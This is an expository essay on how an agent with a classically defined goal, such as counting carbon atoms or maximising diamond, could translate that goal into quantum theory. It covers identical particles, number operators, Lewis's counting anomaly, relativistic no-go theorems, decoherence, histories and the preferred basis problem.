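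Dieks and Lubberdink (2010), in *How Classical Particles Emerge From the Quantum World*, argue that the second reading survives in quantum theory. They first show that even classical mechanics doesn't need the numbers. If we replace a state of n identical particles with the collection of all n! states that differ from it only in the numbering, and apply the laws of motion to each, the predictions stay the same. But anyone who still took each number to name a particle would have to say that all the particles were in the same state, since every number now goes with every position. Dieks and Lubberdink think the familiar claim that all electrons are in exactly the same state comes from the same mistake. On their view, the numbers in the quantum formalism only label parts of the mathematics, and the particles are localised wave packets.

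One might worry that a state could have several descriptions in terms of wave packets. Let |φ⟩ be a packet in the left trap and |ψ⟩ one in the right trap, and let |+⟩ and |−⟩ be (|φ⟩ + |ψ⟩)/√2 and (|φ⟩ − |ψ⟩)/√2. Then

(|φψ⟩ + |ψφ⟩)/√2 = (|++⟩ − |−−⟩)/√2.

The right-hand side does not contain a left atom and a right atom, because |+⟩ and |−⟩ are each spread over both traps. Dieks and Lubberdink show that a state has at most one description in terms of localised, non-overlapping packets. So there is a definite atom in the left trap, and the atom keeper can want it to stay there. In *Identical quantum particles as distinguishable objects* (2019) they conclude that wherever the concept of a particle applies, quantum particles are as distinguishable as classical ones.

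The philosopher Simon Saunders defended the individuality of fermions without assuming that they are localised. He argued that two fermions with opposite spins stand in the relation "has opposite spin to". Nothing can have opposite spin to itself, so there must be two of them, even if no description fits one and not the other. This would give the carbon counter something to count, but it would not help the atom keeper, who needs to pick one out. Dieks and Lubberdink doubt that it helps even the counter. They object that the relation holds between numbers in the formalism, and that someone would first have to show that these numbers stand for physical things.

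Tracking an atom by its location works well in a diamond, where each atom stays close to its own site for a very long time, but less well for free atoms, whose wave packets spread. A packet that starts with width Δr₀ and momentum spread Δp₀ has width √(Δr₀² + (Δp₀t/m)²) after time t. For a carbon atom initially confined to 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the size of an atom, the packet grows by at least 26 metres per second. If two such atoms are released from traps a centimetre apart, their packets overlap within a millisecond. An experimenter who then catches one atom on each side of the room cannot say which came from the left trap, because both assignments contribute amplitudes to the same outcome. In Bohm's theory there would still be a fact about this, because each atom has a path. Contact with the environment tends to keep packets narrow, which is why the problem doesn't arise with marbles.

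Goyal traces the loss to the combination of two facts, that the atoms are identical and that measurement disturbs them. If they were of different kinds, one could tell them apart afterwards by weighing them, and if measurement didn't disturb them, one could watch them all the way through. Physicists ordinarily ignore the symmetry requirement when the particles' states do not overlap, but Goyal stresses that this condition is only ever approximately met, because the tails of two wave packets always overlap slightly. The atom keeper therefore has to decide, without guidance from its classical goal, how much overlap to tolerate before it stops calling an atom the same one, and what to value after that.

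### Counting without numbering

Halvorson and Clifton, in *No place for particles in relativistic quantum theories?*, define a number operator for a region as one whose possible values are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and give the number of particles there. As long as relativity doesn't matter, we can build it by addition. Let Eᵢ be the matrix for "particle i is in the box". Then

N̂ = E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + …

No single Eᵢ has a physical meaning for identical atoms, but the sum of the Eᵢ stays the same when the atoms are renumbered. The natural utility operator for the carbon counter is Û = N̂. It gives every superposition of one-atom states inside the box a value of exactly 1, so the off-diagonal entries that agreement with the old goal did not determine are zero.

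The expected value of N̂ is a mean, and it need not be a number that anybody could find by counting. Suppose there are five atoms in all, in the state

(|3 in, 2 out⟩ + |5 in, 0 out⟩)/√2.

The mean number of carbon atoms in the box is 4, but a count gives 3 half the time and 5 half the time. The carbon counter values this state exactly as much as four atoms for certain. This is consistent with its old goal, which already made it indifferent between four atoms and a fair coin toss between three and five.

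The distinction matters for an agent that only wants there to be at least four atoms in the box. Its utility is 1 for four or more and 0 for fewer. We have to apply this function to each possible value of N̂ and then average, which gives ½. Applying it to the mean would give 1, even though the agent has a 50% chance of not getting what it wants.

### Lewis's counting anomaly

One could also try to translate in two steps, first turning the quantum state into an ordinary description of where things are and then applying the old utility function to that description. Since a wave packet's tails are almost never exactly zero, the first step has to allow for some amplitude outside the region where we say a particle is. Albert and Loewer proposed that a particle is in a region if and only if at least a fraction 1 − p of its squared amplitude is there, where p is some fixed number below ½. They proposed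 this for collapse theories, but a translator could use the threshold with any interpretation.

In 1997 Peter Lewis found that this threshold conflicts with counting. Clifton and Monton (1999) set out his argument in *Losing Your Marbles in Wavefunction Collapse Theories*. Each of n marbles is independently in the state a|in⟩ + b|out⟩, with |a|² just below 1. If we apply the threshold rule to each marble separately, every marble is in the box. But the part of the state in which all n are in the box has weight |a|²ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. So when n is large enough, if we apply the rule to the whole collection, it isn't true that all the marbles are in the box.

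If 10,000 atoms each have a weight of 0.999 inside the box, each one meets a 99% threshold for being inside, but the probability that all of them are inside is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000045.

| Rule | Atoms in the box | Are all 10,000 in? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, atom by atom | 10,000 | Each of them is |
| Threshold, whole collection | No exact number reaches 99% | No |
| Number operator | 9,990 on average, give or take about 3 | Probability 0.000045 |

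N̂ avoids the conflict because it is a sum, so its mean is the sum of the atoms' separate probabilities, whether or not the atoms are independent. An agent that wants all 10,000 atoms in the box also avoids the conflict if it uses expected utility. It values the state at 0.000045, as it would a classical lottery with the same odds.

The atom-by-atom threshold leads to a bad trade. An agent that uses it would choose this state over 9,995 atoms that are certainly in the box, because it treats the state as 10,000 atoms. A count will then find fewer than 9,995 atoms about 93% of the time. The agent would also value 10,000 atoms at nothing if each had a weight of 0.989 inside, and at 10,000 if the weight rose to 0.991. A threshold for the whole collection avoids the bad trade but gives the agent no count at all, unless the agent accepts a range such as "between 9,980 and 10,000".

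A stricter threshold for single atoms could make the two rules agree. If "all in" requires a weight above ½, each of 10,000 independent atoms needs a weight above 0.99993. Clifton and Monton point out that the required weight rises with the number of objects, until no collapse can make any of them count as in the box.

The anomaly began as an objection to the collapse theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, in which each particle's wave function occasionally contracts at random. Ghirardi and Bassi answered that collapses would destroy such a state in a split second. They also calculated that even if all the mass in the universe were made into one-gram marbles, the most likely result would still be that all the marbles were in the box. Clifton and Monton replied that the calculation depends on how much mass the universe happens to contain, and that if the marbles don't interact, their separate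 collapses will leave them in a state with the same problem.

Their own defence is that nobody could ever observe the failure. Suppose that one device checks each marble and another reports the total. The devices become entangled with the marbles, so the joint state contains many totals, each with matching individual records. Because the devices contain so many particles, a collapse almost immediately leaves only one total, and the records agree with it. A person who counts in her head is also a physical system, so the same applies to her. *More about Dynamical Reduction and the Enumeration Principle* contains the objection that this appeal to measuring devices is out of place, since the purpose of such a theory is to describe where marbles are without mentioning measurement.

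I think... the defence protects arithmetic for people who count marbles.

It helps less with translating preferences, because an agent has to value the state before anybody counts. In a follow-up, *Counting Marbles With 'Accessible' Mass Density*, Clifton and Monton add that the threshold doesn't affect what exists according to the theory, only how we apply words like "in the box". If so, an agent has little reason to let its preferences change abruptly at the threshold.

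### Which nuclei are carbon?

So far we have treated "carbon atom" as a basic kind, as it was on the classical list. But a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, some neutrons and usually six electrons, and we have to build N̂ out of these. To do that, we need to say which states of protons, neutrons and electrons contain a carbon atom, and the only guidance in the old goal is the word "carbon".

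Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, bound by the strong force. It leaves the precise meaning of "bound" to the reader, on the grounds that any crisp definition will do if it has no unforeseen maximum, a state that scores very highly but we wouldn't recognise as diamond. A carbon counter might adopt any of the three definitions below, which all agree about an ordinary carbon-12 atom.

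| | Six protons, bound | Six protons with six electrons of their own | Six protons and six neutrons, bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-14 atom | yes | yes | no |
| Carbon-12 nucleus stripped of its electrons | yes | no | yes |
| Carbon-12 atom in a diamond | yes | unclear | yes |
| Three helium nuclei briefly fused in a star | unclear | no | unclear |

A carbon atom in a diamond shares four of its electrons with its neighbours, and since all electrons are identical, there is no fact about which electrons belong to it. Counting carbon nuclei instead of whole atoms avoids this problem, but then a hot gas of bare nuclei counts as much as a lump of graphite with the same number of nuclei.

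The last row concerns how stars make carbon. Three helium nuclei, each with two protons and two neutrons, can form an excited state of carbon-12 that lasts roughly 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. Fewer than one in a thousand of these states settle into ordinary carbon, and the rest fall apart into helium again. The excited state could be considered a carbon nucleus or three helium nuclei passing close to one another. Physicists list it among the states of carbon-12, but strictly speaking it isn't bound. Arbital's utility function adds up the time that each atom spends as part of a diamond. A carbon counter that added up time in the same way would give the excited state almost no weight, so it would hardly matter whether the state counted as carbon.

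Adding up time doesn't help with isotopes. Yudkowsky imagines a diamond maximiser that has just learned nuclear physics and asks whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. It forms the same chemical bonds as carbon-12 but has two extra neutrons. He says we can't guess the answer without knowing more about the agent, and compares the question to whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we describe people in terms of brains and abilities, we have to decide about creatures that have only some of the parts.

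Which nuclei Û counts as carbon would change what the carbon counter does. Neutrons can turn nitrogen-14 into carbon-14, which decays back into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years. If Û counts all nuclei with six protons, the agent should consider bombarding a box of nitrogen with neutrons. If Û counts only carbon-12, this would be a waste of effort. If the old goal was about the weight of carbon, as a nineteenth-century chemist might have measured it, Û should count a carbon-14 atom as about 1.17 carbon-12 atoms. All three operators match the classical goal, because the classical list had only one kind of carbon. Natural carbon is about 99% carbon-12, so evidence from ordinary samples would hardly distinguish them. But an agent that maximises one of them has reason to make unusual samples, where the operators give different values.

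The symmetry requirement applies only among atoms of the same isotope. So if an agent wants to keep a particular atom, and that atom is the only carbon-14 atom in the room, the agent can find it again after any number of collisions.

### No exact counts in relativistic theory

Using N̂ assumes that there is always a fact about how many nuclei are inside the box. This assumption fails in relativistic quantum field theory, which describes matter as states of fields that fill all of space. David Malament proved in 1996 that four modest conditions rule out strictly localised particles. The conditions are that the particle is never found in two separate regions at once, that moving the system and the region together changes no probabilities, that the energy has a lowest value, and that a measurement in one region cannot affect the statistics of a measurement that only a faster-than-light signal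 could reach. Given all four, the probability of finding the particle in any bounded region is zero in every state. *Localizable Particles in the Classical Limit of Quantum Field Theory* (2021) reports that Malament took this as a reason to prefer fields to particles.

A related result by Gerhard Hegerfeldt, which Halvorson and Clifton discuss, makes the conflict easier to see. If the energy has a lower limit, the probability of finding a particle outside a given region is either zero at all times or above zero at almost all times. A particle that is strictly inside the box at noon therefore either never leaves it or almost immediately has some chance of being arbitrarily far away.

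Field theorists could accept this and still hope to count particles, since counting doesn't require each particle to have a position. Halvorson and Clifton rule this out too. They assume that counts in separate regions add up, that the total doesn't change over time, that there is no absolute velocity, and that the last three of Malament's conditions hold, and they show that N̂ is then zero for every region. A carbon counter that required an exact count satisfying these conditions would give every state the value 0, so it would be as indifferent as the agent that looked for fundamental atoms.

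Halvorson and Clifton admit that the total is constant only for fields that don't interact. They add that interactions don't avoid their conclusion, because a theorem of Rudolf Haag's implies that interacting fields have no number operators at all, even for the whole of space. Gordon Fleming defends localised particles by denying that "the particle is in this region" must be measurable there. Halvorson and Clifton answer that the word "in" then loses its main use. An agent might not mind that, since it only needs a value for each state, but the value of its box would then depend slightly on what people do at the same moment on the other side of the galaxy.

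Approximate counting is still possible. A particle detector, in the strict sense, never registers anything in empty space. Halvorson and Clifton show that for any tolerance δ above zero, there are measurements confined to a region that match such a detector to within δ. So the theory itself explains why talk about particles succeeds. A rough measure of the scale of the problem is ħ/mc, which for a carbon atom is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The ordinary quantum spread of an atom in a diamond is more than a hundred thousand times larger, so a method of counting carbon atoms that already allows for wave packets will not be noticeably affected.

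Observers can also disagree about how many particles there are. Each observer identifies particles by how the states of a field oscillate in time, and an accelerating observer has a different time coordinate from one who isn't accelerating. States that count as particles for one are mixtures for the other, and *Nonrelativistic limit of QFT in curved spacetime* (2024) uses this mixing to show that the two generally count different numbers of particles. *Frame-dependence of the non-relativistic limit of quantum fields* (Falcone and Conti, 2023) shows that they agree when the acceleration is low, though they disagree when it is very high. The best-known case is the Unruh effect, in which an accelerating observer finds a warm gas of particles where the other finds empty space.

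The temperature of this gas is ħa/2πck, where a is the acceleration and k is Boltzmann's constant. At the acceleration of Earth's gravity, it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ kelvin. The chance of meeting a carbon atom in such a gas is suppressed by a factor of roughly e^(−3 × 10³³). Carbon atoms would be common only for an observer accelerating at about 10³⁴ metres per second squared, which no observer made of atoms would survive.

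## Does decoherence bring the old objects back?

The number operator gives the carbon counter a value for every quantum state, including states with no definite count. Ordinary boxes never seem to be in such states. If a box contains a diamond, everyone who looks finds the whole diamond. The usual explanation is decoherence, which tends to suppress interference much faster for large objects than for small ones.

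### How the surroundings record a place

Take one atom in the state α|in⟩ + β|out⟩ and let a molecule of air fly past. The molecule bounces differently depending on where the atom is, so it ends up in a state |e_in⟩ if the atom is inside the box and |e_out⟩ if it is outside. The joint state is then

α|in⟩|e_in⟩ + β|out⟩|e_out⟩.

In the density matrix of the atom alone, the diagonal entries are still |α|² and |β|², but the off-diagonal entry changes from αβ* to αβ*⟨e_out|e_in⟩. The factor ⟨e_out|e_in⟩ is the overlap of the molecule's two states. It is 1 if they are the same state, and 0 if some measurement on the molecule could tell them apart with certainty, as it could for a perfect detector.

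One passing molecule may record the place badly. If the overlap is 0.9, each such molecule multiplies the off-diagonal entry by 0.9. After a hundred molecules, the entry has shrunk to a fraction c of about 0.00003 of its original size, and after a thousand, c is about 10⁻⁴⁶. This happens whether or not anyone reads the record or knows that it exists.

The number of encounters grows in proportion to time. When the two places are close together, each overlap falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to the square of the distance between them. This leads to a law that Erich Joos and H. Dieter Zeh derived in 1985 and that Mulder (2024), in *The Classical Stance*, reports:

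ρ(x, x′) → ρ(x, x′)·exp[−Λt(x − x′)²].

Here ρ(x, x′) is the density matrix entry linking the places x and x′, t is time, and Λ depends on how many particles arrive and how strongly they scatter. For a dust particle of 10⁻⁵ centimetres, air molecules alone reduce the characteristic decoherence time to about 10⁻¹³ seconds, a rough figure because the time depends on the distance between x and x′.

Air molecules hit a smaller object less often. In ordinary air, they hit a compact molecule five nanometres across roughly once every four trillionths of a second. One hit is usually enough to decohere it, because the wavelength of an air molecule at room temperature is smaller than an atom. In a vacuum with a hundred-billionth of atmospheric pressure, the hits come almost half a second apart, which leaves time for an experiment.

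Strasberg, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Decoherence, Recoherence and Records in Isolated Quantum Systems*, cite a series of interference experiments that began with electrons and by 2019 had reached molecules heavier than 25,000 daltons, roughly the mass of 2,000 carbon atoms. The carbon counter would be most interested in one from 1999, in which Markus Arndt, Anton Zeilinger and colleagues showed interference with C₆₀, a cage of sixty carbon atoms. The sixty atoms travel together. If the box surrounds one of two paths, the state is

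(|60 in, 0 out⟩ + |0 in, 60 out⟩)/√2.

The molecule has a definite number of carbon atoms but no definite location. An agent that wants carbon anywhere in the laboratory can therefore count as before. The carbon counter gets a value of 30 from N̂, although anyone who counted the atoms in the box would find either 60 or none.

Decoherence also makes the choice of w, the off-diagonal entry that the old goal did not specify for an atom in the left or right half of a two-atom box, matter less. If w is real, an equal superposition of the two places is worth ½ + cw. With w = ½, that value falls from 1 when c = 1 to 0.50001 after a hundred encounters with air molecules. Agents that disagree about atoms in a good vacuum because they chose different values of w would therefore almost agree about atoms in air.

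As with the detector, the interference still exists. Blackshaw and Franklin quote Joos's remark that "destroyed" only means unobservable locally. So decoherence explains why the two parts stop affecting each other, but it doesn't remove either of them.

### From single moments to histories

Objects persist over time. A diamond that is in the box at noon is usually still there at one o'clock, and a goal can refer to this. Suppose a variant of the carbon counter, the guard, wants the box never to be empty between noon and one. The guard has to value whole sequences of counts, but quantum theory does not supply a consistent probability for every sequence.

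The decoherent histories formalism says when it does. Choose a set of coarse facts, such as "empty" and "not empty", that exclude one another and cover every case. For each fact x there is a matrix Πₓ that keeps the part of the state in which x holds and removes the rest. A history h is a list of facts x₁, x₂, …, x_L at successive times. If U is the matrix that carries the state from one time to the next, the history has the matrix

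C_h = Π_{x_L} U … Π_{x₂} U Π_{x₁} U.

The decoherence functional compares two histories h and h′:

D(h, h′) = Tr(C_h ρ C_h′†),

where † means the conjugate transpose. D(h, h) is the weight of the history h, and D(h, h′) measures the interference between h and h′. Histories are decoherent when all the terms with h ≠ h′ are zero. In practice, physicists ask that each be very small compared with √(D(h, h)·D(h′, h′)).

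For example, two mixers in a row always return an atom to where it started. If the atom starts inside the box, the histories "inside, inside" and "outside, inside" each have weight ¼. The probability of ending inside is 1, and the remaining ½ comes from the two off-diagonal terms, which are ¼ each. If something partly records the atom's location between the mixers, these terms shrink to c/4 each.

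When the off-diagonal terms are zero, the weights add up as probabilities should. *Everything Everywhere All At Once* (Strasberg, Reinhard and Schindler, 2024) explains that the coarse facts then behave like a classical random process. The guard can value a state by adding up the weights of all histories without an "empty" in them. De Blanc's formula makes the stronger assumption that the next step depends only on the present state and the action. In a decoherent process, the next step may also depend on earlier states.

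Robert Griffiths, who is not an Everettian, began developing this formalism in 1984. He holds that quantum change is fundamentally random, and he uses the condition to say when it makes sense to talk of probabilities. Everettians use the same mathematics to pick out branches.

### How small are the interference terms?

Blackshaw and Franklin admit that physicists can only argue heuristically about something as complicated as a cat, because concrete calculations are far beyond current methods. Researchers have instead studied simpler models, many of which assume that the environment keeps no memory or that it starts in a random mixture of states. Either assumption risks building in the classical behaviour that the models are meant to explain. Strasberg and colleagues avoided both by solving the Schrödinger equation exactly for an isolated system described by a single state vector.

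Their model represents two identical bodies, A and B, that exchange heat while their total energy stays the same. It has three coarse facts: A has more energy, B has more, or they have equal amounts. The model has D dimensions (independent states), three fifths of which belong to the equal-energy case. Weak, random couplings connect states with different coarse facts, so energy moves slowly. The calculation started from a random state and covered histories of up to five times, with 3⁵ = 243 possible histories at five times. The researchers varied D from 5 to 50,000.

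The average interference term, relative to the weights, fell roughly as 1/√D. A simple argument gives the same rule. The overlap of two history states is a sum of D contributions, each of size about 1/D. If their phases are effectively random, most cancel, and the sum is about √D/D, or 1/√D. The rule would give an average near 0.004 for D = 50,000. By the paper's rough count, each added particle multiplies D by about ten, so the rule gives about 10⁻⁵⁰ for a hundred particles.

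Strasberg and colleagues also calculated the worst case, meaning the largest difference interference makes to the probabilities of any series of measurements at the chosen times. They then tried harder conditions. The table shows how much the interference shrank for each hundredfold increase in D, according to their fitted trends.

| Conditions | Average interference | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Weak coupling, random initial state | 10 times smaller | 6 times smaller |
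| Weak coupling, initial state of exact energy | 8 times smaller | 2.5 times smaller |
| Coupling ten times stronger, five-time histories | 2 times smaller | little or no change |

With the stronger coupling, energy moved so quickly between the bodies that it hardly made sense to speak of each body's energy. So size alone doesn't guarantee decoherence. The facts must be coarse and must change slowly compared with the microscopic motion.

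Random numbers are a crude substitute for the forces in real matter, but physicists often use them successfully for complicated systems. A later calculation with chains of quantum spins agreed with the model for histories spanning up to five points in time. It also found weaker decoherence in systems whose motion is regular instead of chaotic.

The number of carbon atoms in a closed box is the right sort of quantity because it changes only when an atom crosses the wall or a nucleus reacts, and because it is very coarse. A box containing a cubic centimetre of diamond has about 2 × 10²³ possible counts, far fewer than D, which has something like 10²³ digits. Each branch therefore has its own count, and the value of N̂ for the whole state is the average of these counts, weighted by the branch weights.

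The number of atoms in a box need not be perfectly definite within a branch. Suppose the "box" is an imaginary cubic centimetre inside a larger diamond, with walls that cut through the crystal at a slant. Each atom's wave packet is a few trillionths of a metre wide, so several hundred trillion atoms lie partly on both sides of a wall. This makes the count uncertain by about ten million, a tiny fraction of the 2 × 10²³ atoms in the box. The uncertainty practically disappears if the walls run through empty space.

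The atom keeper can also use histories of position to follow its atom's path, as long as no other wave packet of the same isotope overlaps with its atom's.

### Objects as patterns

Decoherence produces histories that look classical, but the quantum state doesn't specify which objects they contain. In his 2012 book *The Emergent Multiverse*, David Wallace addresses this with what he calls Dennett's criterion, after the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett argued that beliefs are patterns in brain activity, and that they are real because they let us predict people far more efficiently than following every neuron would. Wallace applies this to all large objects. For him, a table is a pattern in the quantum state, and it is real because theories that mention tables explain and predict things well. Blackshaw and Franklin quote his line that "a tiger is any pattern which behaves as a tiger." If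 two decohered parts of the state each contain such a pattern, there are two tigers.

Wallace also explains what it means for one theory to contain the patterns of another. There must be a fairly simple map from lower-level histories to higher-level ones that, within some range of situations, turns histories obeying the lower-level laws into histories that approximately obey the higher-level laws. This is close to de Blanc's condition that a map φ should carry the new model's motion over into the old model's. Restricting the condition to a range of situations makes it much easier to satisfy. No informative φ could handle every device that a particle on two paths might pass through, but a φ that sends each state to its path probabilities works very well where the surroundings constantly record the path.

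Mulder accepts the physics of decoherence but objects to drawing conclusions from it about what exists. Suppose a cat is awake in one branch and asleep in the other. We can also write the same quantum state as a sum of two different vectors, each of which mixes awake and asleep. Quantum theory treats both descriptions as correct. Decoherence makes the first one special because only its parts evolve independently, but this is a fact about how the state changes over time. Mulder compares it with the frame of reference that the cosmic microwave background singles out, which is also special but doesn't break the equality of frames in relativity.

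On Mulder's account, then, Dennett's criterion makes the awake cat real, and decoherence alone would not be enough. The criterion involves philosophical commitments. It treats a match between the equations of two theories as sufficient, without "bridge laws" that define the terms of one in the terms of the other, as physicists define the light rays of optics in terms of electric and magnetic fields. It uses explanatory and predictive success to favour some patterns over others. It also requires what Mulder calls the classical stance, a point of view from which the favoured patterns count as macroscopic objects. Mulder claims only that these commitments are substantial and that Wallace hardly defends them, not that they are wrong.

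This objection is less serious for an agent with a goal than for a metaphysician. The carbon counter can supply its own bridge law, because the definition of N̂ and a decision about which nuclei count as carbon together specify what "a carbon atom in the box" means in quantum terms. The agent can use this law without settling whether patterns are real in some deeper sense.

But the agent still needs a reason to care about these patterns in particular. Wallace insists that their usefulness is not just a matter of convenience. In an earlier paper, which Mulder cites, he points out that a system that stores memories in states that decoherence disrupts will soon lose them. The carbon counter has to remember its counts, so decohered patterns will be useful to it whatever it wants. This explains well why the agent would notice diamonds, but not why it should value them. The best reason to value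 them seems to be that the old goal was about things that behave like diamonds.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, rejects the approach more completely. He holds that the obvious way for a physical theory to account for the world we see is to postulate localised things in ordinary space, with large objects being just collections of them. If he is right and there is nothing except the quantum state, the carbon counter's world contains no carbon, however well the patterns behave. Blackshaw and Franklin ask in reply why we should think the fundamental stuff has to be localised. The carbon counter could still count carbon after learning that atoms are arrangements of protons, neutrons and electrons. But those arrangements were still made of smaller things, so Maudlin could accept that step and refuse to treat atoms as patterns in the quantum state.

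### More histories than records

If decoherence were perfect, every history would leave a record. The history states, C_h applied to the initial state vector, would all be at right angles to one another, so some measurement on the present state could reveal which history had happened. Strasberg and colleagues contrast a particle passing through the left slit in the double-slit experiment, which leaves no record, with dinosaurs living on Earth 100 million years ago, which left one. Real decoherence is approximate, and their 2026 paper examines the consequences.

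A space of D dimensions can hold only D mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If D is 10¹⁰ and any two history states overlap by about D^(−0.4), which is 10⁻⁴, the space can hold at least e¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁴³.

The records fail long before that. With only 10⁸ equally weighted histories, the best measurement for telling two of them apart makes a mistake about once in 400 million tries. But a reliable record has to exclude all the other histories at once, and their squared overlaps, 10⁻⁸ each, add up to 1. Strasberg and colleagues calculate that even the best possible record would then identify the right history at most about 85% of the time. In general, this happens when the number of histories reaches D^(2α), where the overlaps shrink as D^(−α) and α is at most ½.

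This result depends on the assumption that history states overlap in roughly the way random vectors do. The researchers derived the figure for completely random vectors and found the same behaviour numerically for three less random kinds of vector. They acknowledge nobody knows how strong decoherence is on the scale of the universe, or whether such long histories matter. If the assumption holds, they think the many-worlds interpretation faces a "branch selection problem", because many histories would look equally classical while only a few could leave reliable records.

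This doesn't affect the plain carbon counter, because its utility depends on the present count, and parts of the state with different present counts are always exactly at right angles. It may affect the guard, whose utility depends on what the count was earlier. In a classical world, the exact present state always determines whether the box was empty at half past twelve, but in a quantum world with too many histories, it may not do so reliably. This is unlikely to be a problem for a real diamond, since the light that scattered from it, or failed to, would have left a huge number of traces.

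Interference can also come back, which physicists call recoherence. The 2024 paper notes that a system with finitely many dimensions eventually returns close to its starting state, so decoherence cannot last forever in it. The 2026 paper covers a different kind of recoherence, which occurs in very long histories. Its model has two coarse states, one twice the size of the other, with up to 60,000 dimensions and 200 time steps. Two states over 200 steps give about 10⁶⁰ histories, far too many to all be at right angles to one another in 60,000 dimensions.

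The researchers grouped the histories by how many steps they spent in the larger state. Groups near the typical number stayed decoherent, and their weights closely matched those of a classical process in which each step depends only on the one before, as in de Blanc's models. Groups far from the typical number interfered strongly with others, in some cases almost completely. An agent whose goal depended on one of these atypical sequences would have no classical description of it, though the total weight of such sequences is very small. The researchers speculate that this interference might be why nobody observes them. They acknowledge the objection that using overlaps in this way may already presuppose the Born rule.

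### How many branches, and since when?

Because decoherence is gradual, a branch does not begin at an exact moment. Mulder describes a grey area in which interference is neither large nor negligible, and in which it may not be possible to say whether a new world has emerged. Any threshold would be arbitrary. If each passing air molecule multiplies c by 0.9, it takes 132 molecules to bring c below 10⁻⁶ and 263 to bring it below 10⁻¹², and nothing special happens at either point. The division into branches is also approximate, since a slightly different way of dividing the state decoheres almost as well.

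The number of branches depends on how finely one describes them. A description that distinguishes three coarse alternatives at each time gives up to 243 histories over five times and up to 59,049 over ten. Blackshaw and Franklin write that branching happens "more or less continuously more or less everywhere", so there is no natural place to stop refining the description. If the box holds ten carbon atoms in every branch, an agent that added up the atoms in all branches would get up to 2,430 with the first description and up to 590,490 with the second, though the box is the same.

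Weights are much more stable. When histories decohere, a branch's weight equals the total weight of the finer branches it divides into. The weighted average count is therefore ten under both descriptions.

Everettians also disagree about where branching happens. Blackshaw, with Nick Huggett and James Ladyman, has argued from a simple model that it spreads outwards from where it starts, while others think it is best to say that the whole world divides at once. Suppose a detector on Earth records an atom's position, and a box of ten carbon atoms is on the Moon. On the first view there is one box until some influence from the detector reaches it, while on the second there are immediately two boxes with the same contents. The carbon counter's weighted average is ten either way, but an agent that wanted as many boxes as possible would need to know which view was right.

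## Is there only one way to find classical objects in the quantum state?

The decoherence calculations described so far all began with a chosen set of coarse facts. If the resulting histories hardly interfere, that family of histories is classical enough for the carbon counter to use. But another family, about different facts, might interfere just as little and give a different number of carbon atoms. Strasberg and colleagues note that this is called the set selection problem in the histories formalism and the preferred basis problem in the many-worlds interpretation.

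### One atom in three boxes

Suppose a carbon atom is in the state (|A⟩ + |B⟩ + |C⟩)/√3, spread equally over three boxes. Nothing interacts with it at noon. Shortly afterwards, someone tests whether it is in the state (|A⟩ + |B⟩ − |C⟩)/√3. The three boxes contribute amplitudes of ⅓, ⅓ and −⅓ to passing this test. These sum to ⅓, so the atom passes with probability (⅓)² = 1/9.

One family of histories distinguishes only whether the atom was in box A at noon. The part of the state in which it wasn't in A contributes ⅓ − ⅓ = 0 to the amplitude for passing the test, so "in A" and "not in A" don't interfere. The family is therefore decoherent, and it implies that an atom that passed the test was certainly in A. But A and B enter both states in the same way, so the family that distinguishes only whether the atom was in box B is equally decoherent, and it implies that the atom was certainly in B.

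Physicists call this the three-box paradox. We can't merge the two families into one that covers all three boxes, because B and C then interfere. Griffiths's version of the formalism forbids combining conclusions from incompatible families, which avoids the contradiction but doesn't determine which family to use. In 1996 Fay Dowker and Adrian Kent argued that the histories approach therefore needs an extra principle for selecting one.

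The plain carbon counter doesn't need to choose a family, since the mean of N̂ for box A at noon is ⅓ under any of them. But the guard, which wants its box never to be empty, may care about the past. If it guards box A and the atom passes the test, the atom was in box A at noon under one family, which is a complete success for the guard, but in a different box under the other.

The conflict disappears if air molecules record which box the atom is in. The three parts then can't interfere, each passes the test with probability ⅓, and an atom that has passed was in A with probability ⅓. So the paradox depends on isolating the atom. Strasberg and colleagues answer the general problem similarly, by considering only quantities that are coarse and change slowly, but this assumes we know which parts of the mathematics are about atoms and boxes.

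### Dividing the world into parts

In *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory* (2025), Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio point out that the space of state vectors is featureless on its own, because a unitary transformation, which preserves all lengths and angles, can turn any state vector into any other. Physicists give the vectors meaning by specifying which matrices represent position, momentum and so on, and by dividing the system into parts.

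Such a division, called a tensor product structure, lets us write every state as a combination of states of part one, part two and so on, as we did for the atom and its detector. Two of these structures count as the same if they differ only by changes within single parts or by the order in which we list the parts.

The same four-dimensional space of states can have very different parts. With an atom and a detector as the parts, the state

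(|in, reads "in"⟩ + |out, reads "out"⟩)/√2

is entangled. But we could also choose a part that tells us whether atom and detector agree, and another that tells us whether the two terms have a plus or a minus sign between them. In that division the same state is simply "agree, plus", with no entanglement at all. Neither of the new parts is an atom.

The atom's density matrix, and therefore the account of how its surroundings decohere it, depends on how we divide the world into atom and surroundings. Wojciech Zurek, one of the founders of decoherence theory, acknowledged in 1998 that the theory takes its "systems" for granted. For identical atoms, the useful division is by region of space, for example into the contents of the box and everything else. N̂ then acts only on the contents of the box.

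One can also specify the parts by their observables. Suppose each part has its own set of matrices, matrices from different sets commute, the sets share only multiples of the identity, and together they generate all matrices. Paolo Zanardi and co-workers showed that exactly one division then fits. So someone who knows which measurements are measurements of the box also knows how to divide the world.

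### Can the energies fix the division?

Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh, who defend an austere version of Everett's interpretation, argued in 2019 that space, fields and everything else emerge from only a single state vector and the list of possible energies. These energies are the eigenvalues of the Hamiltonian, the matrix that determines how the state changes over time. Critics and supporters call this view Hilbert-space fundamentalism, after the space that contains the state vector.

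Their main support was a theorem that Jordan Cotler, Geoffrey Penington and Daniel Ranard published in the same year. A Hamiltonian is K-local in a division if each of its terms involves at most K parts. Most of the forces physicists study act between pairs, so they are 2-local. Most Hamiltonians are not K-local, for small K, in any division. The theorem states that almost no Hamiltonian that is K-local in one division is also K-local in an essentially different one. This holds if at least one K-local Hamiltonian has no second division of this kind, which the three supported with simulations of small cases but didn't prove in general.

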